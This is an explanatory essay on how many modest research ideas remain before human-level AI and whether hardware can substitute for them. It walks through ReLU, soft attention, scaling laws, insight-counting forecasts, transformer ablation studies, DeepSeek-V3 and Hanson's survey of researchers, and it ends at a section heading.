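# How many modest research ideas remain before human-level AI, and does hardware matter more than algorithms?

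## The question and the concepts it uses

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that can do essentially all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Researchers disagree over whether today's methods will get there with enough computing power. Those who think they won't often describe the gap as a number of missing research ideas, which might be three, thirty, or none. Researchers also disagree over whether the number matters. Companies buy more and faster chips every year, and if a missing idea would only make a system cheaper to build, enough extra hardware can replace it.

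Whether more hardware can substitute for a research idea depends on what the idea does. If an idea halves the arithmetic needed to train a system, doubling the hardware achieves the same thing. But no amount of hardware can replace an idea without which a system cannot acquire some skill at all. Someone who thinks the missing ideas would all merely save arithmetic can track chip production instead of counting ideas.

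In this debate, a modest idea is usually one comparable to the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a simple function inside a neural network, or soft attention, which lets a network draw on different parts of its input at different moments. Each fits into a few lines of mathematics and is a much smaller advance than a new paradigm such as deep learning.

### Training, compute and orders of magnitude

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a program feeds examples through the network and scores the output with a single number, the loss, which is high when the output is wrong. It then calculates, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. These rates of change form the gradient. The program nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the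 next batch of examples. A language model trains on stretches of text, and its task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training or running a model takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures the speed of a chip. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the training compute of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, so the total is about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A single chip sustaining 10^14 operations per second would need a century to do this. Training GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million in 2020.

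Numbers of this size are easier to handle in orders of magnitude, that is, factors of ten. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude. There is also a better reason for the habit. When researchers plot the loss of language models against the compute that went into them, the points follow a power law, and Gwern uses the version fitted to GPT-3:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), with C in petaflop/s-days.

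The formula gives a loss of 1.73 at GPT-3's compute and 1.24 at a thousand times as much. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about a tenth. The formula predicts the loss but not which abilities a model will have at that loss, and Gwern concedes that he knew of nobody who could predict them.

Hardware scaling is growth in compute, which happens when chips get faster or cheaper or when developers spend more on them. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute.

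### ReLU and soft attention

Each artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. Without the curve, any stack of layers would collapse mathematically into a single layer. For a long time a common choice was tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out near −1 and +1. ReLU replaces it with

f(x) = max(0, x),

which leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero.

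ReLU's advantage over tanh is in the gradient. To find out how an early layer should change, the training program multiplies the slopes of the curves in all the later layers, along with the weights between them. Where the total is 2, the slope of tanh is about 0.07. Leaving the weights aside, five such layers in a row shrink the signal to under two millionths of its size, so the early layers hardly learn. ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 for every positive total, so the signal passes through five such layers without shrinking. For negative totals the slope is zero, so a neuron learns nothing from some examples, but in practice enough neurons are active for training to work.

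In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues compared the two functions in a four-layer convolutional network, a design for images that applies the same small filters at every position. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, the network reached 25% training error six times faster with ReLUs than with tanh. The team took ReLU from earlier work by Nair and Hinton and used it in AlexNet, their eight-layer image classifier. The speedup was a good reason to adopt ReLU in 2012, but it was measured on one small network's training error, so it is a poor basis for estimating how much compute ReLU saves today.

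Soft attention came out of machine translation. Neural translation systems at the time used an encoder to compress the source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and a decoder to write the translation from that list. Translation quality fell quickly as sentences got longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the fixed-length list was the cause. Their encoder keeps a separate list, called an annotation, for every source word, and the decoder computes a new weighted average of all the annotations for each word of the translation.

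Take the phrase "the red house", whose French translation is "la maison rouge", at the point where the decoder should produce "maison". A small network, which learns together with the rest of the system, gives each source word a relevance score. Say the scores are 1 for "the", 0 for "red" and 3 for "house". The decoder raises e to the power of each score, which gives 2.72, 1 and 20.09, and divides each by their sum, 23.80. The resulting weights are 0.114, 0.042 and 0.844, and they add up to 1. If the annotations were the single numbers 2, 5 and 10 (in the real system each was a list of 2,000), the decoder would receive

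0.114 × 2 + 0.042 × 5 + 0.844 × 10 ≈ 8.88,

which is mostly "house". For the next word, "rouge", the scores change and most of the weight moves to "red".

The attention is soft because every word keeps some weight. Choosing only one word would break the chain of slopes that gradient descent needs, whereas a weighted average changes smoothly, so the system can learn the attention along with everything else. Soft attention also helps with phrases like "the man", which Bahdanau and colleagues note becomes "l'homme" in French. The right French article depends on the noun, so a decoder that matched "the" to one French word in isolation would have to guess.

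They tested the method on English-to-French news translation with BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human reference translations. Attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75 when both models were trained in the same way on the same data, with sentences of up to 50 words. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, still higher than the older design trained on the longer sentences. But Moses, a conventional system that relied on tables of phrases, scored 33.30 on the full test, against 28.45 for the best attention model after longer training. The attention model beat Moses (36.15 to 35.63) only on sentences with no words outside its 30,000-word vocabulary, though Moses also learned from an extra 418 million words of text.

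ReLU made an existing kind of network faster to train. Attention is harder to classify. It helped most on long sentences, where the older design broke down, so it looks more like the removal of an obstacle. But a much larger encoder might also have worked on longer sentences, and the 2014 experiments did not test one.

### Compute or concepts

The best-known case for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward). Sutton argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a wide margin, because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. When researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, it improves for a while and then stalls, and a simpler method with far more compute overtakes it. In 1997 a program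 using massive search beat Kasparov at chess, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search and self-play succeeded at Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models had already beaten methods built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton's argument still leaves room for new ideas, because he objects only to those that write human knowledge into the machine. He grants that modern vision systems still use convolution. ReLU and attention are also consistent with his argument, since neither encodes knowledge about images or a particular language.

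Gwern goes further with the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have a design that can grow more or less uniformly, such as one made of attention layers, they can train ever larger versions and more sophisticated behaviour will follow, because that is the easiest way for the network to do well on all its tasks. His main evidence was GPT-3, which learned new tasks from a few examples in its prompt despite using a simple training method and a 2018 architecture that he thought obsolete. He suspected that the previous generation's recurrent networks would have achieved the same with more compute, and that the transformer, the attention-based design behind modern language models, mostly reduced the compute needed. He had earlier found the argument unconvincing because the method might have needed more text than exists, or a different architecture to handle abstraction. He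 also describes a weaker hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind at the time, that compute matters because it helps researchers search for the right algorithms, which they must still find piece by piece.

Several people who built the present methods think new concepts are necessary. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a feature in the AI news publication Transformer, gathers their reasons. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that scaling language models will lead to human-level AI, and has founded a company to build world models, which learn to predict the consequences of actions. David Silver, who led the work on the game-playing program AlphaZero, is betting on reinforcement learning without human data. Yuan Cao wants to combine language models with explicit symbolic reasoning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the age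 of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and thinks the field has returned to an age of research, but with bigger computers. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, thinks there is about an even chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

Much of their case rests on how little experience people need to learn. A learner driver in Florida must log 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads, plus billions in simulation. This comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, since a teenager starts lessons with years of experience seeing and moving and a brain shaped by evolution, but the gap is still enormous. Language models also stop learning when training ends, because their parameters are then fixed.

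There is less direct evidence that scaling has a ceiling. An article in Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which a small language model, trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board. In a later experiment, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal map of the city was full of impossible streets. Each model was trained on one narrow task, so neither result transfers easily to a system trained on most of the internet. The same article acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The distinction between scaling and finding new methods may also not be clear-cut. In the article, Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, points out that a scaled-up language model might itself invent the missing method,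 although he does not expect this soon.

### Capability in late 2026 and the meaning of human-level

The scaling side gained new data on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper reports internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text they have not trained on. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. With natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% on the correct token. OpenAI says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, or 45%, and a model at about 0.76 began to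 settle open mathematical questions one after another.

Log-perplexity has recently fallen surprisingly fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, about seven times faster. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads the release as evidence that gains from pretraining, the initial phase of learning to predict text, have not run out. That seems right, but the steep segment covers less than a year, the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and the measure doesn't cover the training that follows pretraining.

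The data also don't show whether hardware or ideas caused the acceleration. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, which includes both. A METR commentator who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from more efficient use of compute. AI systems may be supplying some of the ideas. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as before, and it estimated that the growing use of AI in research could explain around 80% of the speed-up, as reported in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most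 informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The newest products are strong but uneven. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within ten days in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists vendor scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 of 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, and 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but misjudges what its user wanted, a complaint that Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* sums up as high intelligence with low wisdom. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. In that data, the tasks that AI systems complete reliably are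 much shorter than the trends predict, and the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

Whether such a system is three ideas short of human level or none depends on how human level is defined. Gwern suggests one standard in passing: predicting text as well as a person does, at about 0.7 bits per character. Prediction error is already falling along a single curve toward that level, and no new concept is obviously necessary to reach it. If the standard is to learn as people do, for example learning to drive from 50 hours of practice, that curve measures the wrong thing and the case for a missing idea is much stronger. The definition in terms of cognitive work falls between the two. Under it, a system can learn from a million times more data than a person if it does the work correctly, but misreading a request is a failure even for a system that can prove new theorems.

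Many public estimates don't define human-level AI. Transformer quotes Hassabis on the ideas still missing for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a common near-synonym for human-level AI) without defining the term. Whether the definition includes physical skill is most likely to change the count of remaining ideas. Some world-model companies pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry, and the footage may lead to an idea that is necessary for a household robot but not for accounting software.

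## Counting past ideas: what counts as one, and how large

To estimate how many modest ideas remain, a forecaster has to start with the ones researchers have already found, which show roughly how large an idea is and how often one turns up. The forecaster must use the same rule for what counts as one idea in the past and in the future. Suppose the forecaster splits past progress into 60 small components but describes the remaining gaps as three broad problems. Research then looks 95% complete, because 60 of the 63 items are done. If the forecaster describes the past as broadly as the future and finds six advances, six of nine items are done, and the same research looks only two-thirds complete.

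The simplest rule is to count papers. Papers have dates and authors, so anyone can check the list, but a paper may contain several inventions or none. A finer rule is to count components, the parts of a system that an engineer could remove or replace separately. A forecaster could also set a fixed gain in performance, such as halving the compute needed for some result, and count how many gains of that size have accumulated. This makes every idea equally large, but it requires measuring the gains, usually by ablation (removing one component and seeing how much worse the system gets). The coarsest rule is to count only changes of paradigm, such as the move from hand-written rules to deep learning.

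### The transformer under each rule

The transformer comes from *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 Google paper on machine translation. The original design had about six main parts:

- Attention, with several sets of weights, called heads, running side by side.
- Residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. The gradient then has a direct route back to the early layers.
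- Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the network to a standard average and spread, and so keeps training stable.
- Position encoding. Attention alone ignores word order, so the transformer adds a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each token to mark its place.
- Feed-forward blocks, small two-layer networks with a ReLU in the middle that process each position separately.
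- An encoder and a decoder, as in earlier translation systems.

The transformer is one idea if we count papers and six if we count components. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) sort changes to the transformer into attention, feed-forward, normalisation and residual, which would make it four. If we count only components that were new in 2017, the total falls to about two, the multi-headed form of attention and the wave-based position code, because residual connections, layer normalisation, ReLU blocks and encoder–decoder pairs already existed. The paradigm rule gives one if replacing recurrent networks was a new paradigm, and zero if the transformer is just another neural network that learns by gradient descent.

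The fixed-gain rule gives no single count for the transformer. Its main predecessor was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from 1997 with gates that help it carry information across long sequences. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), points out that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with model size, and imagines it growing tenfold between the model sizes of 2018 and those of 2025. If each halving of the compute needed counts as one idea, a transformer that started out 8 times as efficient as an LSTM would count as three ideas in 2018 and more than six in 2025, with no change to its design.

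Engineers have changed most of the original transformer. The standard design that Zhao and colleagues use as their baseline has no encoder, and it has a newer position code, a simpler normalisation, gated feed-forward blocks and a form of attention that uses less memory. Only the residual connections remain in their original form. Past ideas can reasonably be counted in two ways here. Counting everything invented gives ten, the six original parts plus four replacements, while counting only what a current model contains gives five.

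Ideas also vary widely in size. In a passage Byrnes quotes, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, describes the advances that AI companies regularly find as compute multipliers. Many are worth about 1.2×, some about 2×, and a rare few about 10×. Because multipliers compound, it takes nearly 13 advances of 1.2× to equal one of 10×. Some well-known ideas are smaller still. Byrnes, relying on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, puts the combined gain from five standard improvements below 1.5×, or about 8% each if they contributed equally. It would take about 28 ideas of that size to produce a tenfold gain. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model and wrote the piece quickly, so his totals are rough, but the sizes would still vary widely even if those totals were far off.

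### The Median Group's list of insights

The Median Group, a research group, made the most explicit attempt to turn a count of past ideas into a date. In 2018 it published a list of major technical insights in the history of AI, with information about their discoverers, and it later revised its model. According to *More Insight Timelines*, a short forum post, the list goes back to China's Han dynasty (202 BC to AD 220). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports in a review of forecasting models that the list included only discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM.

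The Median Group defines an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that improves what a system can do without using more resources. It treats compute as expensive and finite, and assumes allocating it well won't be enough to reach human-level AI without new insights, so growth in computing power doesn't affect the date its model predicts. A reader who thinks more hardware can replace missing ideas will reject the model before looking at its list of insights.

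The user guesses what percentage of the necessary insights researchers have already found. According to Epoch AI, the model fits a straight line to the discoveries since 1945 and assumes that insights will keep arriving at that rate. In its simplest form, the calculation is

years remaining = N × (1 − p) / (p × r),

where N is the number of insights found so far, p is the fraction they represent and r is the number found per year. Take round numbers: 100 insights found, one new insight a year, and a guess of 80%. The total must then be 125, so 25 insights and 25 years remain, though a guess of 50% would make it 100 years.

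Users can enter a range of guesses instead of a single one, or choose a Pareto distribution, a curve with a very long tail. In its basic form, the chance that AI needs more than x insights in total is (N/x)^a, where a controls how quickly the tail shrinks. With the same round numbers and a = 1, there is a 20% chance that 125 insights are enough, a 50% chance that 200 are, and a 10% chance that AI needs more than 1,000, which would take over 900 years. A tail like this probably explains the late dates in Epoch AI's summary of the model, which puts the probability of transformative or general AI at 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median beyond the year 3000.

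When Epoch AI's staff averaged five forecasting models, they gave this one a weight of 0.03 and gave 0.50 to one that estimates how much compute a human-level system would need. The review mentions the straight line as a reason for doubt. The line could be wrong in either direction, since discoveries may slow down if researchers have already found the easy ones, or speed up as more people and money enter the field.

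The forecast also depends on how far back the list of past ideas goes. Han-period Chinese mathematicians could solve systems of linear equations, and neural networks rely on linear algebra, so it is reasonable to include ideas that old. But if a historian adds 20 ancient ideas to the list of 100 and the user still assumes that 80% of the necessary ideas have been found, the total rises to 150 and the number still missing from 25 to 30. The rate of discovery since 1945 stays the same, so the forecast puts AI five years later. A careful user would raise the percentage to compensate, but that requires knowing how the list was put together.

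The LSTM is also an awkward standard because its importance has changed. It was central to language research in 2015, but the transformer displaced it within a few years. A discovery that seemed at least as significant as the LSTM in 1997 may not seem so now, and the reverse is also possible. Every insight that meets the standard counts once, however far it exceeds it. *More Insight Timelines* asks for judgments of relative importance to go with such lists. Those would help, but they would require measuring ideas, which a simple count avoids.

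### Ideas that fail to transfer

A list of historical insights includes only ideas that worked. Researchers publish many more that look good in the original paper but do little anywhere else. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), by Fedus, Narang and colleagues, a largely Google team, is the standard evidence on the transformer. The team rebuilt dozens of proposed changes in one codebase and compared each with the same 223-million-parameter transformer. They trained each version on about 34 billion tokens of web text and then on separate tasks in language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained every version to translate English to German. They kept the training settings almost entirely fixed and, where possible, held either the parameter count or the amount of arithmetic constant.

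Most of the changes didn't help. Transparent attention, which adds extra links between encoder layers and the decoder, lowered the language-understanding score from 71.66 to 54.31. Of the 51 altered versions in the results, 15 ended pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838. These 15 versions represent about seven underlying ideas. Five of them put a gate in the feed-forward block, and the best of these reached a loss of 1.789. Three others added a large store of parameters and used only part of it at a time. Zhao and colleagues count about five meaningful improvements in the same study.

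Fedus and colleagues found that the ideas that succeeded were mostly simple changes, changes that added parameters or computation, or changes originally developed in the codebase used for the test. The last group suggests that an idea's benefit can depend on details of the surrounding code that its paper leaves out. Coding errors are a less likely explanation for the failures, because the team contacted the creators of 12 techniques and all six who replied confirmed that the new versions were correct. Unsuitable settings may explain some failures. Trying 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary transformer had reached 2.182 after the same number of steps.

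Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer ideas and larger models. They tested 19 modifications in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, again with shared settings, and scored each by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Training the unmodified model three times from different random starting points gave a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. Six modifications beat the baseline by more than twice that. But with 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance that at least one useless idea will pass by luck. Only two modifications still passed after a correction for this. Training broke down in all three attempts to use one of them, HybridNorm, in a 3-billion-parameter model.

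The other, Softpick, combines attention and ReLU. In the version Zhao and colleagues describe, the model subtracts 1/n from each of its n attention weights and applies a ReLU to the result. The weights in the translation example, 0.114, 0.042 and 0.844, would become 0, 0 and 0.511, so the model would ignore the two less relevant words completely. Softpick raised average accuracy by 0.9 points.

Two of the 19 ideas survived the correction, but probably more of them have some value. A modification had to gain about 0.6 points to pass, and a modest idea might well gain less. Seven promising modifications also completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. That baseline was a single run, so an unlucky result would make all seven look better than they are, but the gaps are several times larger than the variation seen in the smaller model. The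 ranking also changed a lot. A combination that came seventh in the smaller model came first in the larger one, and Softpick fell from first to sixth.

An idea can also fail a fair test and later prove useful. Hyper-connections, which replace the single residual path through the network with several parallel ones, lowered accuracy by 2 points in the smaller model and broke training in the larger one. The Tencent team had tested a simplified version because its codebase couldn't support the full design. But Raschka reports in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that DeepSeek V4, a 2026 language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a constrained form of hyper-connections called mHC. Raschka warns that many recent changes look like small tweaks in a diagram but are quite intricate. The total number of ideas depends on whether mHC counts as a new idea, a repair to an old one,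 or part of the same idea.

How large an idea appears also depends on the performance measure. One modification, sigmoid attention, raised the final loss by only 2.4% over the baseline but lowered average accuracy by 16 points. A forecaster who counted ideas by their effect on loss would call it nearly harmless. For the same reason, halving the compute needed to reach a given loss is a different unit of progress from halving the compute needed to answer exam questions.

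If most proposals fail, a list of proposed solutions to AI's remaining problems will be much longer than the list of ideas that eventually solve them. The list of past ideas contains only those that worked, so comparing it directly with a list of proposals exaggerates how many ideas are left to find.

### Three techniques in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a recent example of modest ideas adding up. Epoch AI reports in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that it was the best openly released pretrained model of its time and used a tenth of the compute of the next best, Meta's Llama 3. Epoch AI names three techniques behind it: multi-head latent attention, improvements to the mixture-of-experts design, and multi-token prediction.

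Multi-head latent attention, a method from DeepSeek, reduces the memory a language model uses while writing. Models normally store lists of numbers for every earlier token so that attention can reuse them, and in long texts these lists take up much of the chip's memory. DeepSeek's method stores one shorter list per token and reconstructs the full lists when needed. Byrnes places it at the end of a series that began in 2019 with multi-query attention, which saved memory but reduced quality. Later methods recovered most of the lost quality. All of them address the same problem, so the series could count as one idea or several.

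A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. The model can then have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. DeepSeek used more and smaller experts and found a better way to stop the router from overloading a few of them. Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one, so it learns more from the same text.

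If each halving of compute counts as one idea, a tenfold saving amounts to 3.3 ideas. It is probably a coincidence that this is close to three, the number of techniques. Byrnes estimates the gain from mixture-of-experts at about 2×, or perhaps 3× with DeepSeek's refinements. Latent attention mainly saves memory, especially with long texts, and Byrnes doesn't know how to convert that into a saving in training compute. Even if mixture-of-experts gives 3×, everything else would have to account for a factor of more than three.

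Better data could explain part of the tenfold gap. Epoch AI attributes the general fall in training costs, about threefold a year, to data improvements as well as new techniques. But the largest Llama 3 model came out only five months before DeepSeek-V3, so that trend would account for a factor of only about 1.6. Llama 3 may also have been an inefficient model to compare against, because it used its whole feed-forward block for every token. Mixture-of-experts, which avoids this, had been among the successful changes in the 2021 tests by Fedus and colleagues. Some of the gap may therefore reflect Meta's decision not to use an old idea.

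Engineering also made the model cheaper. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes software and hardware choices that reduced memory and processing needs, including 8-bit arithmetic in parts of the model. Shorter numbers make each operation faster and cheaper, but the number of operations stays the same, so they don't explain a tenfold gap in compute if compute means a count of operations. They do help explain the low cost of training, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) puts at a fraction of the cost of comparable closed models.

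The three techniques are real advances, and DeepSeek-V3 combines several of them. But the tenfold figure compares two finished products from different companies, so dividing it by three doesn't give the size of a typical idea.

### Datasets instead of ideas

Some researchers think past breakthroughs should be credited to new data rather than new ideas. Jack Morris argues this in a 2025 essay, *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, which the magazine Freethink reprinted. He names four breakthroughs and matches each with a source of data that researchers had not previously used at scale. In 2012, AlexNet used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Transformers, introduced in 2017, learned from web text. Training on human ratings of a model's answers followed in 2022, and in 2024 reasoning models began to learn from verifiers, programs such as calculators and compilers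 that can check answers automatically. Morris argues that the methods behind all four were much older. The basic way of scoring a language model's predictions comes from Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the reinforcement learning methods go back to about 1992.

An earlier essay on the website Edge, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, supports a similar claim with dates. It covers six successes between 1994 and 2015, including Deep Blue's chess victory and a program that learned to play Atari games. On average, the main algorithm was about 18 years old when the success came, and the main dataset was less than three. These figures suggest that researchers were waiting for data. But the essay repeatedly describes the winning system as using a variant of the old algorithm. GoogLeNet, the image classifier in the 2014 example, used a variant of a 25-year-old kind of network, and by then those variants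 included ReLU. A comparison that counts only the original algorithm leaves out such modest ideas. The dates also don't cover chips. The fastest chips in each system were probably about as recent as the data, so the same reasoning could show that researchers were waiting for hardware.

As more direct evidence, Morris cites researchers who spent about a year trying hundreds of changes to a language model that didn't use a transformer, and eventually matched the transformer-based original when both trained on the same data. He concludes that a dataset limits what any method can learn from it. He thinks LSTMs or something else might have served instead if nobody had invented the transformer. James Betker, then at OpenAI, had reached a similar view after training many generative models. In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), he wrote that models approximate their training data to an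 incredible degree. The programmer Simon Willison quotes his conclusion that nearly all models converge on the same behaviour if they have enough parameters and train on the same data for long enough.

That condition about training time and size matters a great deal, because two designs may reach the same result while one needs a hundred times as much compute, and for years only the more efficient one will be affordable. At the scale of the web, this is a serious problem for Morris's alternative history, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with the size of the model. Morris himself says that each breakthrough "unlocked" a source of data. Calculators and compilers had existed for decades before 2024, but learning from them required a language model good enough to produce some correct answers and a training method that could use those answers. The year of experiments on the rival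 design is also evidence against his alternative history, since it took hundreds of changes to catch up with the transformer.

Morris accepts that research has made models cheaper, but his argument is about what causes the largest jumps. His rule gives four steps in about twelve years, so it is close to counting paradigms. For smaller steps, data and methods both seem to matter. Nanochat, a small language model, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, or roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this saving might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the code to the hardware and 8× from better data. These are guesses chosen to fit the total. Nanochat also learned from carefully selected educational text, which should help more on tests of knowledge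 than on predicting ordinary web pages.

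## Choosing the denominator: how far there is to go in total

A list of 100 past ideas is equally consistent with a field that is 90% finished and one that is 5% finished. To estimate how much remains, a forecaster has to divide the progress so far by the total distance to human-level AI. The Median Group leaves its users to guess this percentage. Other forecasters have asked experienced researchers how far their fields have come, or have derived the total from biology.

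### From a fraction to a date

Suppose research has covered a fraction f of the distance in t years. Its speed was f/t per year, and 1 − f remains. If the speed stays constant,

years left = (1 − f) ÷ (f/t) = t(1 − f)/f.

Robin Hanson, an economist who did AI research from 1985 to 1993, gave the best-known estimate of f. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that the previous twenty years had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level abilities, at least in the areas he knew. At 10%, the formula gives 20 × 0.9/0.1 = 180 more years, and at 5% it gives 380. A fraction of 20% would leave 80 years, and 50% would leave 20.

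When f is small, a slight error in estimating it moves the date by decades. With a twenty-year period, lowering f from 5% to 4% makes the date 100 years later, and raising it to 6% makes the date 67 years earlier. It is hard to believe that anyone can tell a field that is 4% complete from one that is 6% complete. Near 50%, a one-point change moves the date by less than a year. For small errors, the change in years is about t/f² times the change in f, and that multiplier is 8,000 at f = 0.05 but only 80 at f = 0.5.

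Small fractions also make averages unreliable. If one expert says 1% and another says 19%, their average is 10%, which implies 180 years. But the two answers separately imply 1,980 and 85 years, and the average of those is over 1,000. The median number of years is safer, because a few tiny fractions have little effect on it.

The assumption of constant speed can matter even more than f. Suppose the speed of research doubles every decade, and the last two decades together covered 5% of the distance. The earlier decade must have covered 1.7% and the later one 3.3%. The next four would then cover 6.7%, 13.3%, 26.7% and 53.3%, so the remaining 95% would take just under 40 years, compared with 380 years at a constant speed.

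### Hanson's survey of researchers

Hanson wrote his estimate after returning to a conference on uncertainty in AI, where he had presented a paper. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and 7.9% both relevant and worth saying. He asked a few others who had been in the field for twenty years, and they roughly agreed with his 5–10% and with his view that progress had not noticeably accelerated. Over the next five years, he asked the same question of researchers he met at talks, workshops and private events.

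He asked them to judge each field as people had understood it twenty years earlier. Otherwise a researcher could redefine the field around whatever had worked, making progress look better than it was. The table lists most of the answers, along with the years left, which are calculated from the formula.

| Year | Researcher and field | Covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left at constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
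| 2012 | Several conference attendees, uncertainty in AI | 5–10% | steady | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 5% | steady | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | steady | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall, computer-assisted training | under 1% | no answer | over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 20% | no answer | 80 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
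| 2014 | Timothy Meese, early human vision | 5% | slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning | 10% | slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden, no particular field | 5% | no answer | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley, big data analysis | 5% | faster | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz, language | 10% | faster | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault, robotics | 5% | faster | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | no answer | over 3,980 |

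Boi Faltings and Kautz also said that constraint satisfaction programs, which search for solutions that obey a set of rules, had already reached or passed human level twenty years earlier. Peter Norvig agreed with Cardie and Faltings but gave no percentage.

Few respondents saw acceleration, but there were more than AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, reports on its page *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). The page's text mentions only one, which was true of the answers up to 2014, but its table now includes three later answers. Of the nine answers about pace, four were "faster", three "steady" and two "slower". The differences may partly reflect when people answered. All three answers from 2012, the year of AlexNet, were "steady", while both answers from 2016 described an acceleration within the previous five years.

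Hanson's sample is small and informal, drawn from people he happened to meet. The spread between fields is a bigger problem for the forecast. Depending on which field is used to represent AI as a whole, human-level AI had already arrived, was 80 years away, or was more than 3,980 years away.

### AI Impacts' two extrapolations

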